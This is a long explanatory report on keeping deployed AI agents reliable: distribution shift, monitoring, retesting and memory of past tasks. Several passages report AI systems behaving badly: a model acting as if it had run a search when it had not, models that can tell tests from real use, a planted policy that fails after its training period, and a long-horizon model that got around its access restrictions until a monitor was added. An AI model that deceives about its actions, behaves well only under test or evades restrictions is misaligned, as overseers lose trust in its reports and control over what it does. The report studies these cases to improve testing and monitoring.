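$$D^2 = 2\,E\lVert X-Y\rVert - E\lVert X-X'\rVert - E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $E$ stands for an average and the double bars for the length of a vector. The formula takes the typical distance between the batches and subtracts the typical distance within each. For two underlying distributions, $D$ is zero only if they are identical.

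If each embedding is a single number, the first batch might be $\{0, 2\}$ and the second $\{3, 5\}$. The four distances between the batches are 3, 5, 1 and 3, which average 3. Within the first batch, the four ordered pairs have distances 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1. The second batch also averages 1, so $D^2 = 2\times 3 - 1 - 1 = 4$ and $D = 2$. Some software leaves out the distance from each point to itself, which gives $D^2 = 2$ here. The two versions converge as batches grow, but an analyst should use the same one throughout.

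Two samples from an unchanged source will show some distance, so the analyst needs to know how large $D$ would be by chance. One method is to pool the points, divide them again at random many times and recompute the distance each time. The numbers 0, 2, 3 and 5 can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The other two splits give $D^2 = 2$, so the real split is the most extreme, but chance alone would produce it one time in three. The test becomes informative with hundreds of requests in each batch.

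Even a large and certain distance does not show whether the agent succeeds more or less often, because the distance may be the same whether requests move towards work that is easy for the agent or work that is hard for it.

### What 192 shifts did to small models

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures both how far user prompts shift and how much performance drops as a result. Its method, LENS, uses English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and considers three reasons why the prompts a model receives might differ from those it was trained on.

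They sorted the prompts by date into twelve equal batches, which they call months. They grouped users by date of first appearance and number of prompts per day, which gave eight usable groups. They also chose nine regions, among them California, Tokyo, Moscow and Paris. For each shift over time, they sampled the training data from everything up to one month and took the test prompts from a later month. For the other shifts, the training data came from one group or region and the test prompts from another. This produced 64 shifts over time, 56 between user groups and 72 between regions, or 192 in all.

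They then trained three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, for a total of 81 trained models. Each training example paired a user's prompt with the answer an OpenAI model had given. For each shift, they compared the trained model's answers to 100 test prompts with those of an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the same source as the test. GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

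The table gives the results, averaged over the three base models. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most similar. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Between user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Between regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

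Seegmiller and Preum summarise the damage as a 73% average loss, meaning the share of comparisons lost. This is not the same as a 73% fall in success, because a model can lose a comparison with an adequate answer. The losses should also be judged against an even split of wins and losses. Excluding ties, the models with older training data lost about 54% of their comparisons, while those trained on a different user group lost 98%.

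A change of users did far more damage than the passage of time, even though by MAUVE the prompts of different user groups were more alike than those of different months. Within the time comparisons, MAUVE distance and loss both rose as the training data got older. The distance may therefore work as a warning sign for one kind of change, but it cannot rank different kinds by the harm they do. The choice of measure also matters, since perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, hardly distinguished the user groups from random samples.

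Part of the contrast comes from the design. The oracle for month 7 trained on a sample from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its examples came from month 7, and many came from the same months as its opponent's. The oracle for a user group trained entirely on that group. It may also have had an unfair advantage, because heavy users of WildChat often resend the same template with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but near-copies by the same person could have remained. These might explain how a model could lose 98% of its contests to another that differs only in whose prompts it trained on.

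These numbers are not a forecast for a company whose agent runs on a large general model, because the experiment tested small models, trained on at most 10,000 examples each, on single chat replies and used another language model as the judge. The practical lesson is to check new customer groups and regions separately, since a manager who measures the agent's success every month on a mixed batch of requests could easily miss that it serves a new group badly.

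### When the damage comes from earlier decisions

The decomposition treats every task as separate and attributes a failure in June to the work done in June, so it does not suit an agent whose decisions have consequences for years. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, a simulated consumer-lending company in which an agent acts as chief financial officer for 132 months. The company starts with \$15 million in cash. If its cash ever falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

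Each month the agent may make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance or asking for a forecast, and then take one action. It can close the books, which gives it an accurate account of the company's finances, or try to raise money, or do nothing. Investors may refuse, and if they agree, the money takes one to six months to arrive. The economy follows a fixed path, based on real history, that the agent cannot see in advance. Conditions are favourable at first and worsen after about 40 months.

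Most runs ended in bankruptcy between months 40 and 60. Han and colleagues report that 16% survived to the end, although the survival rates they list for the eleven models average about 19%. Five models, including GPT-5.4, never survived. Cash in those models' runs peaked at \$39 million to \$45 million, whereas the two finance professionals who played the same game built up more than \$150 million and survived every time. The best model was the small Qwen3.5-9B, whose cash peaked at \$100 million and which survived 80% of its runs. A model from the same family, more than 40 times its size, survived 20%.

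The failures had different causes. GPT-5.4 investigated the company in the first month, then did nothing in 99% of months until the money ran out. The large Qwen model kept requesting forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Both companies were still solvent in month 30, so measuring reliability by survival up to then would have revealed no problem. Most of the damage from the downturn came from what the agents had failed to do while conditions were good.

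These results may not generalise far, because every run contained the same downturn and each model had only about five runs. Better models have also appeared since March 2026, when Han and colleagues were still testing. The comparison may also overstate human performance. The two professionals had more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience, as did the two experts who checked the simulation's full course for realism. If they were the same people, they could have known that a downturn was coming.

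The benchmark suggests that a test of an agent managing a budget or a stock of goods has to include at least one change in conditions. The test should also record the agent's reserves throughout, as well as whether the agent has failed.

### Monitoring without knowing the outcomes

All of these measurements require knowing whether each task succeeded, which in ordinary use often becomes clear only later. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may be discovered only when a customer disputes a charge, and loan defaults, which happen months after the decision to lend.

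The manager can still estimate the mix part of the drop in reliability immediately, because it depends on the old success rates and the new shares, and the new shares come from the requests alone. The insurer could have predicted a success rate of $0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.74$ before anyone graded a new claim. It would have had to grade new claims to measure the remaining three points, the within-task part.

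Records of an agent's steps can also stand in for outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and recommends looking at the whole sequence of steps, because the final answer may not show that the agent looped, made a pointless tool call or reached a correct result by an unsafe action. The retailer could track steps per request, errors from the refund tool, and how often a customer writes again within a week. Each of these measures can mislead. For example, the refund tool returned no errors when it began to issue store credit in May.

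There is little evidence that such monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine test theirs in live use. For generative AI, much of the evidence comes from vendors.

A detector that compares new requests with old ones can raise false alarms or miss real failures. It raises a false alarm when the requests change in a way the agent handles well. When the retailer opens in a second country, half the return requests may arrive in another language, and the energy distance will jump even if the agent reads both languages equally well. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing detectors for this weakness. False alarms can also occur because a detector checks the wrong messages. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a monitor for coding agents that compared users' prompts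 with examples of good and bad behaviour. It repeatedly raised false alerts because it mistook automatic messages from the harness for users' prompts. Filtering out these messages removed an estimated 80% of the false alerts in Wang's own sessions.

The opposite error, missing a real change, is more serious. The retailer's new return window changed $p(y \mid X)$ but not $p(X)$, so a detector that uses only the requests compares two identical distributions and can't find the change, however much data it has.

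Comparing several models, one of the main alternatives to measuring distance, does not solve this problem either. The method assumes that models which agreed on familiar cases will disagree on cases they cannot handle. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* develops a version that is mathematically guaranteed to detect harmful shifts, under certain assumptions about how the data change. But if three models all read the old policy page, they will wrongly agree that a customer who writes after 45 days should get a refund.

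Somebody therefore has to check some outcomes, and a language model can make a small number of human checks go further. Let the model grade $N$ tasks, writing $g_i = 1$ if it judges task $i$ a success and 0 if not. People grade a random sample of $n$ tasks, with results $y_j$. The corrected success rate is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - g_j).$$

Suppose the model approves 88% of 10,000 tasks. On 200 tasks that people also check, the model approves 90% and people approve 80%. The model's approval rate is ten points too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate for all the tasks is 78%.

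How much this helps depends on how often the model is wrong. If people alone graded 200 tasks and found 80% successful, the standard error would be 2.8 points. Adding a model that misjudges 14% of tasks, as this one might, would only reduce it to about 2.6. A model that misjudges 4% would reduce it to about 1.4, roughly as much as quadrupling the human checks would. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to a question-answering model and reports much shorter delays before an alarm. It also reports more precise estimates when the grading model is more accurate.

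It also tracks false alarms over the whole run, which matters because monitoring repeats the same test many times. A manager who tests for a fall in reliability each week, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year if the weeks are independent. Methods for continuous monitoring use a stricter threshold to keep the total risk over the run at the chosen level.

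The human graders can catch errors caused by the new return window only if they apply the new policy themselves and check requests that it affects. The 30-day limit covers purchases from 1 April, so the first affected request cannot arrive before 2 May, and checks made in April would have found no such errors. Suppose that later in May one return in twenty falls under the new limit, and the agent gets every one of them wrong. A random check of 60 returns would then have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors.

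## When tests run before deployment stop vouching for the agent

Tests before release are meant to catch errors before they reach customers, whereas checks on live requests find them only afterward. Suppose the retailer ran its agent on 300 test requests in January and it issued no wrong refunds. If its true rate of wrong refunds were 1%, the agent would make no such error in 300 independent tests only about 5% of the time. The manager could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%, as long as customers' requests resembled the test requests.

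*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* treats that condition as a matter of external validity, the connection between the setting of a test and the setting of use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that the connection can fail when the inputs change or when their relation to outcomes does. Let $u$ be the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible for the kinds of request they covered, and $\lambda$ the share of current work of kinds they did not cover. If the tested kinds have not themselves changed, all that follows from the tests is

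$$\text{failure rate} \le (1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda.$$

With $u$ at 1% and a tenth of the work untested, the limit is 10.9%. Running 3,000 clean tests of the old kind instead of 300 would lower it only to 10.1%. This is a worst case, and the agent probably handles many of the new requests well, but the manager needs evidence other than the January tests to conclude that.

The agent's replies also affect what customers write next. If a new version starts asking for photographs of damaged goods, the conversations will no longer look like the transcripts the retailer used to build its tests. The retailer also can't assume that the agent with the best test score will be the best in use. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

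### How well tests have predicted use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way for OpenAI to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecast was the rate of misbehaviour in those replies. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the forecast got the direction of change right 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right 54% of the time.

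Some forecasts were still far off. Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the rate after deployment was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. Even with a perfect copy of the live environment, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 because what users asked had changed.

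A few months of drift in ordinary chat made these forecasts only moderately worse. That is somewhat reassuring for a retailer whose customers slowly change their habits, but less so for one that replaces its refund tool. An agent's tools are part of its environment, so a test that calls the old tool from April doesn't closely match the conditions the agent faces in May. The forecasting study also left out business accounts and Codex, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

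### Models that hold several policies

Besides new kinds of request, another danger is that a model can do well on its training and test tasks by following a policy, a rule for responding to prompts, that fails on other tasks. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models that hold several such policies, then observed which one further training brought out.

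The simplest experiment used multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B, with the same questions appearing under both labels. A policy named Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while a policy named Bob did the reverse. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate equal numbers of transcripts from each policy. Afterwards, the model began its replies with "I am Alice" about half the time and "I am Bob" the other half.

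They then applied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, using only questions labelled A and rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. When they trained on B instead, the results reversed. Training had changed which policy the model followed rather than making it forget any science, since the questions were the same.

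An idealised version shows why. Suppose the model picks one policy for each prompt, choosing policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. Each policy has an adjustable score $\eta_i$, and $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, so raising a policy's score makes the model follow it more often.

Let $r_i$ be the average reward that policy $i$ earns on the training tasks, and $\bar R = \sum_i w_i r_i$ the average for the whole mixture. Training by gradient ascent then changes each score $\eta_i$ at the rate

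$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best reward shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. The equation doesn't include behaviour on tasks outside the training set, so training doesn't penalise a policy that fails on them.

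The effect persisted across several versions of the experiment. With a model 27 times as large, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other. In a version with six labels and twenty policies, training on three labels brought accuracy to about 60% on those three and to zero on the others. Another version replaced the labels with two real kinds of task, science questions and reading comprehension. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on it from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on science from 37% to zero.

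### Training on one year and failing in the next

In the experiment closest to the retailer's problem, Barzdukas and colleagues put a year from 2024 to 2027 in front of each question. They planted three policies in the model, with cutoff years of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each policy answers questions marked up to its cutoff year and refuses later ones. To imitate a model that starts out adapted to 2024, they took 80% of the transcripts from the 2024 policy, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy. They then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first on 500 questions marked 2025 and the second on 500 marked 2026.

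| Stage | Most common policy | How often the model followed it | Years that policy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 2024 cutoff | 78% | 2024 |
| After training on 2025 | 2025 cutoff | 81% | 2024 and 2025 |
| After training on 2026 | 2026 cutoff | 96% | 2024 to 2026 |

Each round improved accuracy on the year it covered. Accuracy on 2027 was 0% at every stage.

In the first round, the policies with cutoffs in 2025 and 2026 both answered questions marked 2025, so they earned the same reward, and nothing in that reward favoured the policy that would still work a year later. The 2025 policy started with three times as many transcripts as the 2026 policy and ended up at least four times as common, as we would expect from the result about ties. A developer who tested the model on fresh 2025 questions at that point would have seen a clear improvement but learned nothing about how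 the model would do on 2026 questions.

The experiment therefore shows that fitting recent tasks does not necessarily determine behaviour on later ones, but it does not show how often this happens. All three planted policies refuse questions marked 2027, so no choice among them could have produced an answer. An ordinary model probably has a strong tendency to ignore the year, and if that tendency starts with more weight than any cutoff policy, the same result about ties favours the developer. The questions were also easy, and the years were clearly visible. Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to make the experiments more realistic in several ways at once.

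They ran the experiment because they worried about deceptive models, which would behave well on tasks that seem to predate the end of their training and pursue other aims on later ones. The experiment reproduces only the change in behavior, which they point out could also occur in models with no hidden aims. For example, a model might mistake a purchase date later than anything in its training data for a typo and refuse the return.

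Real models have cues that could serve the same purpose as the labels. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it identified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and mistook 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one, but its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave after deployment than it would be if the model could not tell.

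Developers can reduce the risk by removing signs of the date from prompts, as Barzdukas and colleagues suggest. The retailer can't do this, because its agent needs the purchase date to apply the return window. It could instead rerun its January tests with every date moved forward by a year and the test policy unchanged. The right answers would stay the same, so a clear drop in the agent's success rate would have to come from the dates.

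### Hebbar's proposal to keep training on recent work

In 2025 Vivek Hebbar described a method called online training to address the gap between training and use. As Barzdukas and colleagues summarise it, a developer would frequently train the model on batches of some of the most recent deployment tasks. The model's latest training tasks would then never be much older than the tasks it is given.

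The experiment with years is a counterexample to the strongest version of this idea, that a model which keeps up with recent tasks will also behave well on the next ones. Live tasks always come after the latest training batch. If a model could tell live tasks from training tasks and behaved well only on tasks up to its last update, each round of training could move that cutoff forward without removing it.

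The case against the more modest version is weaker. Hebbar proposed frequent updates, but the experiment had only two, a year apart, and its policies changed behaviour only at the turn of a year. If a model starts refusing requests on 1 January and another policy within it would answer them, a developer who trains on each week's work could correct the problem in January, while one who trains once a year might not do so until December. Frequent training also makes the cue harder to use, because last week's requests look much more like today's than last year's do.

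The protection from frequent training depends on what the agent can do between updates. If it wrongly refuses returns for a week, the retailer can apologise and pay. If it can delete customer records or move large sums, a single bad action before the next update may do unacceptable harm. Frequent training also relies on someone grading the new tasks correctly, and a refusal is much easier to spot than a slightly wrong refund.

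### A model that worked for longer than its predecessors

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a testing failure that involved no planted policies. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on its own for very long periods, and which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model took unwanted actions, including getting around restrictions on its access. OpenAI says its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. The company paused access to the model.

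Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new model often kept trying. OpenAI suggests that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss this behaviour, and that a useful evaluation should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. It does not describe the earlier evaluations in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether longer versions of the same tests would have revealed the problem.

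OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Replaying past incidents is a reasonable way to check a repair, but it covers only failures that have already happened.

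### When to test again

The retailer itself makes most of the changes that weaken old tests, so it can decide in advance which changes require new tests.

| Event | Example at the retailer | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New type of task | Customers start to ask for exchanges as well as returns | New cases of that type, with a success rate of their own |
| New or changed tool | The refund tool starts to issue store credit | What reached the customer's account, as well as whether the call worked |
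| New user group | The shop opens in a second country | Requests written by customers there |
| New permission | The agent may refund \$500 without approval, up from \$50 | Old cases with larger sums, and attempts to trick the agent into paying |
| Change in what the agent has stored | The agent has written a note on bundled returns | Old cases again, with the note in the memory store |

The retailer should test the agent again when it gives the agent a new permission, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, because the same mistakes can do more harm. One wrong refund in a hundred may be acceptable at \$50 each but not at \$500. The retailer should also test again when it changes the model, gives the agent much longer tasks, or sees the measures of drift described earlier jump without a known cause.

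Stored notes make retesting difficult because an agent that writes one after every task changes slightly every day, and the retailer can't repeat all its tests that often. It could collect new notes during the week and let the agent use them only after it passes the tests with them. Some problems may still appear first in live work. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how harmful aims might arise only on inputs that a model receives in use and then spread from there.

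Official rules have begun to include such triggers, though mainly for the companies that develop the most powerful models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires developers to assess risks before releasing such a model and before any significant update. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies that sign the code must set out before release what will trigger an evaluation. Deciding early also makes sense for the retailer, because an engineer about to replace a tool has an incentive to think the change is too small to test. But the retailer's list needs to cover more than model updates, because it can change a tool, a permission or a note without changing the model.

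Singapore's guidance on agents is closer to the retailer's situation. IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, recommends testing an agent's accuracy, tool use and adherence to policy before deployment. Because nobody can foresee every risk, it also recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. In May the retailer could have sent 5% of its refunds through the new tool for a week and checked that the money reached customers' cards before using the tool for the rest.

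## How an agent turns past tasks into notes it can use again

A gradual rollout can catch a mistake before it reaches many customers, but the agent will repeat the mistake unless it can read about it afterwards. In February, the retailer's agent discovered that a bundled return needs one refund per order. For this to help the next customer, the harness has to record what the agent did, and a person or a program has to judge whether it worked. The agent then writes a lesson based on the record and stores it with a description of when it applies. When another bundled return comes in, the agent has to find the lesson and act on it. If the lesson turns out to be wrong, someone has to revise it.

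Three earlier systems introduced much of this loop. In Reflexion (2023), an agent criticises its own failed attempt in words and uses the criticism on its next attempt. ExpeL (2023) extracts reusable lessons during a training phase. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single document of strategies and rewrites it as new problems arrive.

### Full records or short lessons

The simplest memory keeps a full record of every task and shows the agent the records of tasks most similar to its current one. Nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter. But full records are long, and they include the agent's mistakes as well as its good decisions.

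Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026) tested such a memory in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, using a stream of planning puzzles in which each puzzle appeared once. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 62.8% of them with no memory, but only 39.4% when it could read records of similar puzzles. Three systems that stored distilled lessons scored between 62.8% and 72.8%. EvoLib, which Xu and colleagues built, scored highest.

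Full records did better in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. An agent that filled its context with transcripts of past attempts succeeded 41.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for an agent with no memory, and did about as well as Reflexion. But the agent attempted each task five times in a row, so its latest transcripts usually showed the same task. Full records probably help most when the same task returns, and may mislead an agent when the next task only looks similar.

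A company can also keep both the lesson and the record it came from. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) store each lesson with a link to its record. The agent reads only the lesson, and an engineer who doubts it can look up what happened.

### Who judges the work

Live use often leaves only a log of the session, without the grade that a benchmark returns (talk published by AI Engineer, 2026). To tell whether a task went well, the retailer can check the outcome (for example, whether the customer confirmed that the right amount arrived), ask a supervisor for a correction, or have the model judge its own work.

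A correction gives an agent the most information because it includes the right answer. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a simple version, used on a software platform of more than 35 services, in which every review comment that the team accepts becomes a permanent rule in the agent's instruction file. Microsoft describes a method that stores users' corrections for immediate retrieval and periodically distils them into more general rules. Corrections take staff time, though, and a customer who received the wrong refund can't usually tell the agent which step it got wrong.

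Self-judgement takes no staff time, but its accuracy varies a great deal with the task. Xu and colleagues measured how often a model scores a correct solution higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The model did so 99% of the time on the planning puzzles and 67% of the time on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems for which it had to write its own tests.

Even with the weaker signal, EvoLib raised GPT-4o's pass rate on BigCodeBench from 29.7% to 40.8%. Most of that gain may have come from extra attempts, because drafting many independent solutions and keeping the one that scored best reached 37.2% with the same amount of compute. Xu and colleagues say their method suits work where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking a refund decision is often no easier than making it, because an agent that misreads the return policy will probably misread it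 again when it checks.

### Verdicts compared with corrections

Tablan and colleagues used the simulated bank's 97 tasks to compare two kinds of feedback. One agent was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, while another also received corrections after it failed. A language model played the customers, and an attempt succeeded if it left the bank's database in the right state.

| Model | What the agent learned from | Tasks solved on first attempt | Tasks solved on fourth attempt | Success rate over all four |
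|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Nothing | 6 | 7 | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 5 | 14 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 9 | 23 | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing | 22 | 24 | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 26 | 48 | 39.7% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts alone added 3.9 percentage points to the success rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2. Adding corrections brought the gain to 10.6 points, with an interval from 5.7 to 15.7. The stronger Claude model gained more from corrections, 14.9 points, so the benefit of the notes was not limited to weaker models.

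The agent that received only verdicts learned less because a verdict rarely showed it what to do. After a failure, it could write a warning against what it had just tried, but it had to find the right action by itself. Once it had succeeded at a task, however, its next attempt at the same task succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent with corrections and 61% for the agent without memory. The agent with corrections had also solved harder tasks, which may explain why it repeated its successes less reliably.

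### One rule from failure to success

Task 024 is a best-case example of the loop. Mistral Large failed it four times without memory and four times with verdicts alone. With corrections, it failed the first attempt and succeeded on the next three.

After the failed attempt, the harness gave the model the conversation, the verdict, the correct actions and a list of the differences between those actions and the model's own. The model then had to write a one-sentence rule in the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". The WHEN half had to name the customer's goal and some visible behaviour that distinguished this customer from others with similar requests. The THEN half had to copy the correct tool names, products and amounts word for word. If an essential value was missing, the harness rejected the rule and showed the model what to add.

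For the retailer's bundled returns, such a rule might read: "WHEN a customer returns items from several orders in one message THEN call the refund tool once for each order, with that order's number and amount."

The bank agent also stored a question with each rule, phrased as a future agent might ask it in the middle of a task. On the second attempt, the agent had to search for the rules on its own because the harness never inserted notes into the conversation. The customer's first message came with a reminder to search memory before replying and to reread any verified rule before changing an account. The agent could ignore a rule, but it had to explain why the rule didn't apply.

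When two similar situations called for different actions, the agent had to combine the rules into one with a branch for each situation. The retailer would need such a rule for its return window: 60 days if the customer bought the item before 1 April, and 30 days if they bought it on or after that date. If these were two separate rules, the agent might find only the wrong one.

### How far the bank experiment reaches

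Corrections helped Mistral Large solve 22 tasks that it never solved without memory, but Tablan and colleagues' task-by-task results show that only four of them followed the same pattern as task 024, with one failure and then three successes. The agent solved 13 of the 22 only once in four attempts. It solved three on the first attempt, before it could have stored any lesson from that task.

The count of 22 probably overstates the effect for another reason. An agent that fails a task four times may succeed on the fifth try by luck, so a second run without memory would probably have solved a few of those tasks too. The average success rate avoids this problem because it counts all 97 tasks.

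The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the later tasks in the first round, its memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Yet its first attempts went about as well as those of the agent without memory. The measurable benefit came only when it repeated a task. Tablan and colleagues think this may be because each task in the benchmark tends to depend on its own rule.

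The notes transferred between models. Claude Sonnet 5 never solved task 024 without memory, but solved it in two of four attempts with Mistral Large's notes. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Claude's notes, compared with an average of 17.0% while building its own. Part of that advantage came from starting with a full memory, since its own notes had raised its success rate to about 24% by the fourth attempt. A company could therefore keep its notes when it changes models, or pay for a strong model to write notes for a cheaper one to use.

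Tablan and colleagues varied the feedback and the source of the notes but did not remove parts of the system one at a time, so the experiment can't show how much the reminder, the check for missing values and the list of differences each contributed. They also ran each condition only once, and they work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

### Finding the right note

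An agent with thousands of notes can read only a few before it acts. The usual method compares embeddings, the vectors described earlier, and picks the notes whose descriptions are closest to the request. This takes little compute and needs no labels, but it depends on wording. Fang and colleagues observe that "I want an Amazon Prime membership" and "Sign me up for Amazon Prime" mean the same thing but may fall short of a strict similarity threshold.

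The agent can also label notes by the tool or application they concern and by the type of task. At the retailer, a label for the refund tool would bring up the note on bundled returns whenever the agent was about to call that tool, however the customer had phrased the request. A label for the type of task would bring up the note for any return. But labels fail if the agent attaches the wrong one, and a frequently used tool may have hundreds of notes.

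Fang and colleagues at IBM compared several ways of choosing notes. Their system records strategies that worked, ways of recovering from errors, and shortcuts. For example, an agent that removes items from a shopping cart one at a time gets a note about the single call that empties the cart. A language model traces back through the agent's reasoning to find what caused a failure, since an error at step 15 may come from an assumption made at step 3.

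The system was tested on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated applications for everyday purposes such as shopping, music and payments. Its tasks are grouped into scenarios, usually with three variants of the same job, and a scenario counts as complete only if the agent succeeds at every variant. The notes came from other tasks, so the test measured whether lessons carried over to new work. GPT-4.1 wrote the notes and carried out the tasks.

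| Notes written about | How the system chose notes | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Whole tasks | Similarity of at least 0.5, three closest matches only | 66.7% | 48.2% |
| Whole tasks | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 70.2% | 57.1% |
| Whole tasks | Similarity of at least 0.6 | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Parts of tasks | Similarity of at least 0.6 | 73.8% | 57.1% |
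| Parts of tasks | A language model, using application and task type | 73.2% | 64.3% |

With one setting, the agent did slightly worse than with no notes. Using only the three closest matches seems to have left out useful guidance, while a higher threshold helped by removing notes from unrelated tasks. More notes are not always better. On the easiest tasks in the set the notes came from, the agent completed 100% without notes and 94.4% with them. According to the news site OmniAssist, an IBM study of eight models found that the right amount of guidance depends on the model.

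The agent completed more scenarios when the language model chose the notes than when they were chosen by similarity, but it didn't complete more tasks. Fang and colleagues suggest that the language model picked notes more consistently across the variants of a scenario. This is plausible, but the sample is small. The percentages are based on 56 scenarios, of which the agent completed 28 without notes, 32 with notes chosen by similarity and 36 with notes chosen by the language model. On the hardest scenarios, the best version raised completion from 19.1% to 47.6%, or from 4 to 10 out of 21.

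IBM reports smaller gains for ALTK-Evolve, the framework it built from this work: 8.9 points in scenario completion overall and 14.2 points on the hardest tasks. On a test set of the same size, that would be about five more scenarios completed, three of them hard. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions or settings. IBM's figures are a safer guide to what a new user might gain, because Fang and colleagues' best result comes from the best of several configurations tried on the same test tasks.

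### Changing the probabilities directly

An agent can read the right note and still fail to follow it, especially when its context is long. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning, a method from Li and colleagues, adjusts the probabilities of the model's possible actions without changing its weights, so it doesn't rely on the model to follow notes.

After each task, a language model gives every step $t$ a reward $r_t$ for its contribution to the result. The method then computes the value of the action taken at that step as

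$$G_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, r_u,$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of rewards that came much later. The memory stores the situation, the action and this value.

When the agent reaches a new situation $s$, the method retrieves the most similar stored situations. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the average value over all of them, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ the average over those in which the agent took action $a$. The difference, $\hat A(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)$, is the estimated advantage of that action over what the agent usually did. The model also gives each possible action a score $z(s,a)$, called a logit, which determines its probability. The method replaces that score with

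$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\,\hat A(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly past experience counts.

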